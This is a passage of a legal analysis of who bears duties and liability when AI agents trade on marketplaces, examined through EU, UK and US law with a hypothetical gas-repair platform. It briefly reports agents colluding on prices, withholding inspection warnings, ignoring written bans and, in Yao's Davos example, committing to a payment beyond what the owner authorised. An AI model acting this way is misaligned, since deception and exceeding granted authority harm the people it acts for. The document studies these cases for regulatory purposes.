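If the operator replaces the rule with a machine-learning system that predicts which contractor will work most safely, the operator becomes the provider and deployer of an AI system, perhaps a high-risk one. The new system may prevent accidents, but it brings legal obligations that the old rule did not, so an operator that wants to avoid the AI Act has a reason to keep its matching simple.

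The Act treats orchestrators just as unevenly. If a language model decides at runtime that the lowest bid received within two seconds should win, its decision is the output of an AI system. If a person writes the same rule into the code, the rule is ordinary software, even though the householder faces the same danger.

A regulator could answer that the fixed code is part of a larger AI system. The Act treats a user interface as a component of a system, even though an interface need not be intelligent. Matching code that connects several agents might also be a component, but only if the agents and the marketplace together form one system.

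### When linked agents count as one system

Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a more complex one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same would apply to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

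The aim is to prevent evasion. A recruitment company might use one agent to collect CVs, another to summarise them and another to suggest interview times, and describe each as a minor office tool. If the agents together determine who gets an interview, the company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting up the work. Paragraph 76 excludes functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision.

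The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, so a final version could change the wording of paragraph 75. The paragraph concerns only classification and does not identify the provider of a combined system whose parts come from different firms.

#### The repair marketplace

Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses. Point 4 covers employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment. It includes AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and evaluating people's performance at work. Many repair contractors are sole traders, and the European Commission treats a sole trader as a natural person even when acting commercially. A system that assesses both companies and sole traders falls within the uses that refer to natural persons, but one meant only for assessing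 companies does not.

The original two-second rule is not based on the contractor's behaviour or characteristics, and its code is not AI. To call the marketplace high-risk, a regulator would have to argue that the buyers' and contractors' agents together form a system for selecting workers. The operator would reply that agents working for opposite sides of a deal are not parts of one system. Nugteren also reads the paragraph narrowly, as covering configurations that serve one high-risk purpose but not the collective risks that arise when agents under separate control interact.

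The operator might instead use a machine-learning system to rank contractors by ratings, punctuality and past complaints. That system would allocate work based on individual behaviour. It would also profile people, which rules out the Article 6(3) exemption for minor or preparatory tasks. Asking a person to approve each match would not change the high-risk classification, because the Commission looks at the system's purpose. If buyers' agents send their preferences to the ranking system and act on its answers, paragraph 75 supports treating the whole arrangement as one high-risk system. The operator would most likely be the provider, because it connected the parts and offers the service under its own name.

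Even this case is uncertain. Hiring someone to mend a boiler looks more like buying a service than recruiting a worker, although under Recital 57 of the Act the relevant working relationships should include people who provide services through platforms. One of the draft's examples also helps operators. In it, a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data, so an operator could try to describe a contractor's ratings as business data.

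If the ranking system is high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to manage reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Point 4 exists mainly to protect workers from unfair treatment, but the duty to manage risks covers other people too. A provider that ranked gas contractors without asking whether they had a licence would struggle to defend its risk assessment. The Act could lead to a licence check on a marketplace with an AI ranking system, but probably not on one that uses the cruder and more dangerous rule.

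#### A marketplace for ordinary goods

The joint purpose of agents on a second-hand phone marketplace is to buy and sell phones. Annex III does not list that use, so paragraph 75 does not apply. The high-risk duties are therefore not triggered even if a seller's agent promises one phone to two buyers, pricing agents collude, or the operator keeps inspection warnings from buyers, as the software did in BazaarBench. Other laws may forbid some of this conduct. Nugteren, for example, thinks competition law may be a better remedy for cartel-like collusion.

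The disclosure duties and the bans still apply. The European Commission considers the ban on harmful manipulation particularly relevant to agents. But that ban protects people whose behaviour the AI distorts, so it less clearly covers a listing that tricks another agent into overpaying. If the marketplace also used AI to judge whether individual buyers could afford to pay in instalments, that would be a high-risk use, because it assesses a person's creditworthiness.

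### When the duties apply

Most of the duties discussed here do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 25, 26 and 27, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the new regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

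| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI content by generators already on the market before August 2026; a new ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including employment |
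| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices |

A system that is already on the market when the high-risk duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. For systems that public authorities are meant to use, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A repair marketplace that launched an AI ranking system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it unchanged without taking on the new duties. It might also be able to rewrite its bidding rules without losing the exemption, if those rules are not part of the AI system's design.

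### How far the law would have to move

Hacker and Holweg call for oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer". An orchestrator directs many other agents, so its mistakes can spread further than a single agent's. They consider whether the law should create a category for widely reused "base agents", including orchestrators. Suppliers of these agents would have to assess and reduce risks much as the developers of the largest models do.

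They see several advantages. One supplier could fix a problem for all its customers. The software around a model can create risks that a test of the model would miss, and some agents run on models too small to come under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Other agents, such as one that installs security updates on laptops around the world, could do widespread damage in uses that are not on the high-risk lists.

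On the other side, they argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose developer may already have to manage it. A new category would burden the small firms that build agents, and it would overlap with cybersecurity law and the revised Product Liability Directive. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform. Their specific proposals for the AI Act are more modest:

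- a fixed schedule for human review of autonomous agents in high-risk uses
- confirmation that a deployer becomes a provider when it moves an agent into a field such as medicine
- a right for these new providers to get information from the developer of the model

The July amendments go some way towards the last proposal, since Article 25(4) now expressly mentions suppliers of AI models.

Their case for waiting is reasonable for an orchestrating agent, because a model's developer can test how well the model delegates tasks. It is weaker for a marketplace, because the developer cannot foresee the marketplace's rules. None of the three proposals would give any duties to the operator who writes those rules.

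Nugteren starts closer to the marketplace problem, with agents from different firms that no single company can fully observe. She was a policy fellow at Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and also works on responsible AI at Microsoft. To show that safe components can form an unsafe system, she cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. Their paper, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, is about deliberate misuse, so the result is weaker evidence about accidents between agents than it sounds.

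Her evidence about investigations is more directly useful. Zhang and colleagues found that even advanced AI with access to the logs identified the agent responsible for a failed task only 53.5% of the time, and the step where the task went wrong 14.2% of the time. After an accident involving several firms, each provider would have only its own logs, and the Act contains no procedure for combining them. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other systems, but each provider does so separately.

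Nugteren makes nine recommendations, mostly for the Commission and its AI Office. They include tests of how agents behave when they compete or cooperate, identifiers that other agents can verify, joint investigations of incidents, and a way for outsiders to report suspected failures. She also suggests templates for deployers to specify safeguards when they buy an agent.

An operator is well placed to carry out much of this list. It can refuse agents without identifiers, keep a shared log and run a test market before admitting agents. Nugteren holds that those who can see more should bear more responsibility, so she would have model developers document what they know and deployers test agents in the setting where they use them. A marketplace operator sees more of the interactions than anyone else, yet none of the nine recommendations gives it a separate role.

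Nannini and colleagues rely most on the Act's existing text. They argue that an agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system, and that the legal duties that apply to it depend on where it works, what it does and whose rights it affects. They want the agent's provider to begin with a full inventory of its actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it could affect. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

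Such an inventory would help the provider of a bidding agent notice that the repair marketplace does not check licences. The provider could warn its customers or block the agent from gas jobs there, but it could not add a licence check for everyone else's agents. This approach covers agents well but the marketplace's own rules only indirectly.

One idea in the July amendments could be extended to operators. The European Parliament and Council explain that, under the new ban on AI-generated intimate images, a provider that keeps effective control of its system through a platform may be expected to follow up on misuse and report it. This resembles the control test for operators, but the duty still falls on the provider of an AI system.

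The Commission alone could not extend this idea to every marketplace. Nugteren suggests that it use Article 7 to classify sufficiently autonomous agents as high-risk, but Article 7 lets it add only uses of AI within the eight areas Annex III already covers. Trade in ordinary goods is not among them, and fixed matching code is not AI. A duty on those who write such code would need new legislation or a different legal basis, such as the Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms whether or not they use AI.

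## Duties under platform and consumer law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's general law on companies that store or transmit other people's information. The repair marketplace is not exempt merely because the two-second rule is ordinary code, but it is less clear whether the DSA requires anything useful of the operator who wrote that rule.

The duties get heavier as a service becomes more public and larger. The table follows the text the Council of the EU published when the Act was adopted in 2022.

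| Type of service | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any host, meaning a service that stores information for its users | Publish its terms and apply them fairly (Article 14); accept notices of illegal content (16); give reasons for removals and suspensions (17) |
| Marketplace where consumers buy from traders, unless a small firm runs it | Identify traders (30); design the interface so that traders can meet their legal duties (31); warn buyers about illegal goods and services (32) |
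| Platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks (34 and 35) |

An agent marketplace is probably a host, because it stores listings and bids at its participants' request. The Act defines a user as a natural or legal person. An agent is neither, so the user is the contractor or householder it acts for. A contractor therefore still has a trader's duties when an agent places the bid.

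The marketplace duties in the second row apply only to services that make information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A platform that posts a gas job where any contractor's agent can read it meets that test. An orchestration system that offers the job to ten approved suppliers probably does not, so these duties would not apply to many orchestration systems.

### The hosting exemption

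Under Article 6, a host is not liable for information that a user asked it to store if the host does not know the information is illegal, or removes it quickly after finding out. In a claim for damages, the host also loses this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious and did not act.

If an operator loses the exemption, national law decides whether it is liable. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* explains that the EU's earlier e-Commerce Directive, which contained much the same exemption, did not specify when a platform is liable.

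In the repair case, the unlicensed contractor's bid is probably "illegal content", since the definition includes information about services that break national law. The operator never looked at the bid, so it would normally be exempt from liability for storing it. It could lose that exemption if it receives a notice, which anyone can send. A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A neighbour's report that the contractor is missing from the public gas register could meet that test, because the operator can confirm it in a minute.

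The exemption seems to reward operators for not looking for illegal content. Article 7 reduces the problem, because a host does not lose the exemption solely for searching in good faith. But the host still has to act on what it finds. An operator that checked its contractors, found 50 without a licence and left them on the site would be in a worse position than one that had never checked.

Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' information. Requiring a licence number from everyone who bids for gas work would hardly count as general monitoring, but requiring the operator to read every message for signs of danger would come much closer.

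A victim might do better to complain about how the job was awarded than about the bid, because no user supplied the two-second rule. Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, a law firm's guide, quotes a recital that denies the liability exemption for information from the provider itself and for providers whose active role gives them knowledge of, or control over, users' information. The operator could answer that, under another recital, indexing, searching and recommending do not by themselves prove specific knowledge of illegal activity. That answer seems incomplete, because a victim can criticise how the operator awards gas jobs without proving that it knew about this contractor. Still, this argument rests on the recitals' wording, and a court might treat automatic matching as part of ordinary hosting.

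Article 6 has two further limits. First, the exemption does not cover users who act under the host's authority or control. Recital 23, as Hannes Snellman reproduces it, gives the example of a marketplace that sets the trader's price. The repair marketplace does not fit that example, because buyers cap the price and contractors bid below it. An orchestrator that fixed the pay and told each contractor when to arrive would come closer.

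The other limit concerns claims under consumer law, where a marketplace loses the exemption if it would lead an average consumer to believe that it, or someone under its control, provides the service. Consumers can make this mistake more easily when an agent buys for them. A householder may never see the contractor's profile, only a message from the marketplace that an engineer will come on Tuesday. The Act does not explain whose impression matters when the agent read the listing and the householder didn't. The marketplace could easily reduce the risk by putting the contractor's name in the confirmation.

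### Terms, in words and in code

Article 14 requires a service to publish any restrictions on the information users may provide, including those that algorithms apply. The terms must be easy to understand and in a machine-readable format, which suits agents. The service must also tell users about significant changes.

A rule that rejects every bid after two seconds arguably restricts what users may provide, even if it exists only in code. If so, the operator would have to publish it. A contractor could read the rule and build a faster agent, but publication alone would not make the rule safer.

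Article 14(4) adds a duty to apply and enforce these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' rights. If the marketplace bans unlicensed gas bids but never applies the ban, this paragraph gives a regulator some basis to act. Enforcement matters because written bans had so little effect on agents in the Cournot experiment. But the article leaves operators largely free to choose their restrictions, even careless ones, so if the marketplace has no such ban, there is nothing to enforce.

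### Checking who the traders are

Articles 30 and 31 fit the repair marketplace best. Before a trader can offer anything to EU consumers, the marketplace must obtain:

- a name, address, telephone number and email address
- an identity document or electronic identification
- payment account details
- the trader's number in a trade register or similar public register, if it has one
- a signed promise to offer only lawful products or services

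Magentic Marketplace admitted traders on the basis of a name and description it had not checked. A commercial marketplace serving EU consumers could not lawfully do this unless it qualified for the small-firm exclusion. Requiring identity documents would also make it harder for a banned contractor to return with a new agent, which was easy on Moltbook.

The list does not mention professional licences, and an unlicensed contractor can truthfully leave the register number blank. The promise to obey the law is more useful, because Article 30(2) requires the marketplace to make "best efforts" to assess whether the trader's information is reliable and complete, using free official databases or supporting documents. If a country has a free online register of gas engineers, an operator that accepts a contractor's promise without checking the register has arguably not made its best efforts.

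The operator could argue that it only has to check that the contractor made the promise, because the same paragraph makes traders liable for the accuracy of the information they supply. The stricter reading fits the word "reliable" better, and would also require the licence check for jobs that consumers order.

Article 31 requires the operator to provide an interface that lets traders identify their services clearly and give buyers the information the law requires before a contract. The Act defines an interface as any software, not just a website. A bid format with fields only for price and date would not comply if it left traders no room for those details. The operator must also make reasonable efforts to randomly check official databases for products or services that authorities have identified as illegal.

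These duties assume that somebody reads the information disclosed. The marketplace must show the trader's details and promise where it presents the service, but an agent that takes the first offer may ignore them, and its owner may never see the page. The operator could put the contractor's licence status in a field that agents can read, and show it again to the householder before confirming the job. BazaarBench gives some reason to expect this to work, because buyers' agents in it mostly backed out of deals when they could see a problem.

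If the operator learns after the explosion that the contractor was unlicensed, Article 32 requires it to tell other consumers who hired that contractor in the previous six months. It must name the contractor and explain how to seek redress. Several other households could then have their boilers checked.

The articles also give traders some protection. A contractor the marketplace refuses or suspends under Article 30 has a right to complain, and a host must give reasons when it suspends an account. These rules partly address the worry that nervous operators will exclude honest contractors.

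The largest gap is the exclusion for small firms, which EU law defines as those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. At a commission of €15 per job, a marketplace could arrange about 667,000 jobs a year before its turnover passed €10 million. Software can do most of the work of running such a marketplace, so it may have little trouble staying under the staff limit too. The duties also do not apply to a marketplace that serves only business buyers, such as property companies, even though a gas explosion is just as dangerous in a rented flat.

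### Systemic risks on the largest platforms

Articles 34 and 35 come closest to imposing a safety duty on the party that writes the rules. The largest platforms must assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider their ranking systems, "any other relevant algorithmic system", their terms and how they enforce those terms. The risks include illegal content and harm to consumer protection, public health and people's physical wellbeing.

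A platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. These may include changing the service's design or terms, or testing its algorithms.

If the repair marketplace were large enough, its operator would have to assess how a two-second window affects gas safety. It might have to test the rule with several models, since the same rule can affect them very differently. The assessment must also consider deliberate manipulation and "automated exploitation" of the service, which would cover an attacker who floods it with agents.

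But the threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and agents do not count as users. Even if every agent that Moltbook advertised had counted as a person, the site would have reached only a thirtieth of the threshold. A marketplace where the agents of 10,000 firms made a million deals a day would also fall far below it. The number or value of deals would be a better measure of the danger. Even an operator above the threshold might argue that a few gas accidents are not a "systemic" risk.

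### Russmedia and checks before publication

The hosting exemption protects an operator much less when users' posts contain personal data. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave the leading ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), in December 2025. The case concerned a Romanian classified advertising website owned by Russmedia Digital. In August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement there stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her telephone number and photographs, which the person used without her consent. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but it had already appeared on other sites.

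A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A second court reversed the decision because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and a third asked the CJEU how to interpret EU law.

The CJEU held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning a party that decides why and how to process personal data. The user had written the advertisement, but it reached the public only because of the marketplace. *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment* (Korpisaari, 2026) explains that the operator of such a marketplace may be a joint controller with the user.

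The operator must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as details of someone's health or sex life, before publishing them. It must check whether the advertiser is the person described and, if not, refuse to publish unless that person has given explicit consent or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures to stop other sites from copying the data. The operator cannot use the hosting exemption as a defence for breaching these duties.

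The court's reasoning resembles the control test for identifying an operator. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court treated Russmedia as setting the parameters of publication through the marketplace's design, although Russmedia neither wrote the advertisement nor knew about it. Joint controllers do not necessarily bear equal responsibility. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, finds the result less surprising because Russmedia had also reserved wide rights to reuse its customers' advertisements, but adds that much more limited activities can make a platform a controller.

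Lawyers disagree about the ruling's reach. A post on LexBlog urges caution because the case involved sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy. *Toward a Two Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms*, by the law firm August Debouzy, says the reasoning would very likely apply today, although the facts predate the DSA. Article 2(4) of the DSA supports that view because it leaves data protection law unaffected.

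Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) criticizes the ruling, noting that Russmedia could be liable even though it had complied with the rules on notice and removal. Keller (2026), another critic, expects the ruling to encourage platforms to remove far more lawful expression (*In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*). The operator of an agent marketplace, for example, may find it easiest to comply by blocking any post that mentions an illness.

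Suppose a householder's agent submits an advertisement for a boiler repair and, to get it done quickly, adds that the householder's mother has lung disease. That is health data about someone other than the advertiser. Under Russmedia, the operator should identify it before the job becomes public and refuse to publish it without the mother's explicit consent or another legal ground. If bidding opens automatically, software has to do the screening. The ruling concerned public advertisements, so private messages between two agents may be treated differently.

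Someone hurt by bad gas work cannot rely on Russmedia, because the contractor's missing licence is not a privacy breach. But the ruling shows that EU law can require a marketplace to check posts in advance because of its own role in publishing them. The obstacle to a similar duty for physical safety is that no law imposes one.

### British regulators and the suppliers of agents

British regulators have recently focused on personal agents, which act for an individual. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a statement about how existing law applies to these agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out its expectations of "firms bringing these products to market". According to Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the DRCF warns these firms in the letter to approach regulators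 "early and openly", and notes that not all of them have done so.

Those expectations apply to a marketplace operator if it also supplies an agent, but they do not give it a separate role for writing the rules that other firms' agents follow.

In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses titled *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should test its agent, have a person check its decisions regularly and correct problems quickly. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also be ordered to compensate customers.

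On the repair marketplace, this guidance applies most directly to the contractor. If the contractor's agent wrongly tells a householder that the contractor has a gas licence, the contractor cannot blame the company that sold it the agent. The operator is in the same position if it uses its own agent to deal with customers.

One of the CMA's examples, a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals, is similar to a marketplace that offers a buying agent. The business should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results, any links with suppliers and any particular limitations. An operator following this advice should probably tell householders that the first qualifying bid wins and that nobody checks licences. Few people would accept a gas job on those terms, so disclosing them might lead the operator to change the rule. The example fits less well if householders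 bring their own agents. The operator still must not mislead its customers, but the guidance does not discuss any duty to design a safe market for other people's agents.

The CMA took the same approach when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November. In a statement that day, it argued that suppliers will always know far more than customers about how an agent works and what might go wrong, so they must understand the risks and act on them (CMA, 2026). It also said that customers need to be able to control what the agent can access and how much it does alone, and should not be surprised by what the terms say about who is responsible when something fails. Meta made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussions with the CMA.

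The argument from superior knowledge could also apply to operators, although the CMA's statement does not extend it to them. Meta knows how Muse works, but only the repair marketplace's operator knows how often its fastest bidders are unlicensed.

### Financial permission for operators that handle money

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks at what a company does, so its rules can apply to an operator that supplies no agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), also from 24 November, is for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents in finance. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports the FCA's warning that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation.

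*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need FCA permission. The operator of a home repair marketplace may therefore need permission if it holds a householder's money until the job is finished, but may not if it leaves payment to a bank. A marketplace that starts outside the rules can come within them later, for example by adding loans for new boilers.

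Authorised firms and their senior managers remain responsible for AI systems they buy. They must consider the resilience of their own platforms and their commercial partners' platforms. The FCA also asks them to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it has permission to do and whether to accept a payment it orders. A bank could respond by refusing to serve a marketplace that keeps no record of the owner's consent, which would put indirect pressure on the operator even if it does not need authorisation.

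*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers, and that it has given examples of good and poor practice. Authorised firms also have a Consumer Duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm. This duty concerns financial services. It would be a powerful rule for the repair marketplace if it covered repairs, but as it stands the operator could have excellent payment controls and still send an unlicensed contractor.

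### The FTC chair on agents as tools

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chair, Andrew Ferguson, described an agent as a tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Ferguson objected to language that makes agents sound human because companies can use it to avoid blame. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He does not want new laws yet, and would first see whether existing consumer and product liability law is enough.

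This puts responsibility on the company that gives an agent its instructions, which on a marketplace is usually a participant. It is less useful when no single participant ordered the harmful result. The buyer's agent asked for a repair, the contractor's agent offered one, and the operator's rule matched them. But the operator told its own matching software to choose the first qualifying bid, so the comparison with a tool could make the operator responsible for that choice, although Ferguson did not draw that conclusion in the remarks.

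Ferguson's record suggests he would be cautious about pursuing operators. In 2024, the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the agency should not punish the developer of a general tool because other people could use it to deceive. As chair, he had the order cancelled the following year. The operator of a general marketplace could make a similar argument about dishonest sellers. The argument would be weaker for a matching rule that the operator wrote and applied, but the FTC would still have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

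Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. This is sensible advice, but it is one columnist's reading of a speech. On a marketplace, the operator would hold only part of that record.

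## Dividing liability in court

Most breaches of platform and consumer law lead to a fine or an order to stop. Someone who wants compensation usually has to sue. Suppose the faulty gas repair injures a neighbour and causes €40,000 of harm. The neighbour has never used the marketplace, so its terms of service cannot limit the claim. The neighbour could consider suing four parties.

| Defendant | Basis of the claim | Main difficulty |
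|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Careless work | May have no money, or may have disappeared |
| Buyer | Careless choice of contractor | The operator's rule made the choice |
| Model developer | Defective product or careless design | The model may have worked properly |
| Operator | Defective or careless matching | It did not do the repair, and the law may treat it as an intermediary |

### The contractor and the buyer

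The claim against the contractor is the easiest to win. In both Europe and the US, someone who does gas work carelessly owes compensation to the people it injures, and working without a licence makes carelessness easier to prove. But if the contractor has only €5,000, the neighbour will not get more than that.

Because the contractor is independent, the neighbour would have to show that the buyer chose badly. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests reading the log of a person's exchanges with an agent to find where the agent departed from the task. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman had authorised it to arrange access, but not to agree to a payment of that size.

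In the repair case, the log would show no such departure, because the buyer's agent posted the job within its limits. The mistake came later, when the operator's rule picked the winner. Yao's categories all describe a person working with an AI system, so they don't cover a marketplace between two agents.

### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the old law still covers earlier ones. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

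Under the Directive, software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt. The Directive does not apply to services as such, so a faulty boiler repair is not a defective product.

The neighbour could still have a claim against the company that supplied the contractor's bidding agent, perhaps because the agent bid for gas work without asking whether its owner had a licence. The court would assess whether the agent was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, considering its design, its foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. The supplier therefore has to think about the marketplaces where its agent will bid. The model developer is less exposed because,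 as the maker of a component, it is liable only if the model was itself defective and made the agent defective.

#### Could the operator be a manufacturer?

The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. The Directive also covers ordinary software, so the two-second rule can fall under it even though the rule seems too simple to count as AI under the AI Act. The neighbour could argue that the operator built a defective matching program, because people are entitled to expect software that assigns gas jobs to check for a licence.

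The operator could reply that it provides a matching service, and that services are outside the Directive. That argument could well defeat the claim, and courts have yet to rule on it. The operator could also say that the contractor caused the explosion, but under Article 13, a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect also caused the damage. The neighbour would still have to show that the missing check made a difference, since licensed contractors make mistakes too.

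The operator's service could also count as a component of someone else's product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer has authorised the connection. For example, a marketplace might qualify if an agent is sold with access to it. But making a connection technically possible does not amount to authorising it, so an agent's supplier is not responsible for every marketplace the agent can reach through a standard such as A2A.

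#### When a platform stands in for the seller

Article 8(4) covers online platforms directly, but only for defective products. Suppose the contractor bought a gas valve through the marketplace from a manufacturer outside the EU, and the valve leaked. The neighbour can ask the operator to identify a responsible company in the EU, such as the importer. The operator is liable if it fails to name one within a month and the sale meets the Digital Services Act's test for misleading an average consumer about who the supplier is.

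An operator can avoid this liability by keeping good records of its traders, which many marketplaces must already do. The rule helps an injured person find someone to sue, but gives the operator little reason to check whether the valves are safe. If the operator imports the valves itself, it has an importer's full liability.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The operator's logs are likely to be the best evidence of how the contractor got the job. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The order can include compiling new documents from existing material, so the operator might have to produce a readable history of the bids.

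The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The neighbour could get this help without explaining how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

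The Directive leaves the disclosure of evidence by third parties to national law. A neighbour who sues only the agent's supplier might therefore struggle to get the operator's logs. This gives the neighbour a reason to sue the operator as well, even if that claim is weak.

#### Money lost without an injury

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, with exceptions for business property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it excludes most of the harm in the market experiments. A manufacturer could be liable if its agent deletes a family's photographs, but not if its pricing agent overcharges buyers.

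National law may still provide a remedy for such losses, usually if the claimant can prove fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to pursue. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI and let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

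Some members of the European Parliament want to try again. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss are among those who see gaps in the law after recent incidents involving AI companies' experiments. Jahangir notes that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Reviving the 2022 text would do little to help the neighbour, because it concerned harm from AI systems, not from ordinary code.

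### Negligence and shared fault in the US

The law professor Ryan Calo argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to hold AI companies strictly liable under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. The neighbour would then have to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the injury.

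Anat Lior, another law professor, tells Axios that a court need not always look inside an AI system, because it can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light. The operator's mistake is similarly easy to see if its marketplace gave gas work to a contractor without asking for a licence.

The neighbour would find it harder to show that the operator owed them a duty. American courts are reluctant to make a company protect strangers from someone else's carelessness, but less so if the company's own conduct increased the danger. The operator would argue that it only listed the job, as a noticeboard does, and the neighbour could answer that it also chose who got the job.

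The model developer can also rely on the component-parts doctrine. A company that supplies a sound part is not normally liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product, unless the supplier played a substantial role in designing that product. The doctrine fits a developer that sold a general-purpose model to the maker of a bidding agent well.

If several defendants are liable, the court has to divide the loss. Suppose the loss is $40,000, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the contractor, who has $5,000, and 30% to the operator. The result depends on the state's rules:

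- If each defendant pays only its own share, the operator pays $12,000 and the neighbour receives $17,000 in total.
- If the defendants are jointly and severally liable, the neighbour can collect the full $40,000 from the operator. The operator can then pursue the contractor but will recover at most $5,000.

California combines the two rules. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $25,000 of the loss is economic, the operator could owe up to $29,500. Joint liability matters most when the contractor has no money, which is also when the economic case for making the operator pay is strongest.

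#### California's AB 316

A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or show that somebody else was partly at fault.

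The contractor therefore can't defend itself by saying the bidding agent acted alone, and neither can the agent's developer. AB 316 makes less difference to the operator, because the operator would blame the contractor, which the law still allows. The two-second rule probably isn't AI under this law either, because the definition in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill is much like the EU's. But if the operator used a machine-learning system to rank contractors, it could not excuse a bad match by saying the system made the choice on its own.

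### Section 230

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 could end the claim against the operator before a court considers whether the operator was careless. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The contractor provided the bid, so the neighbour cannot sue the marketplace just for displaying it. Unlike the EU's hosting exemption, this protection does not end when the service learns that the information is illegal.

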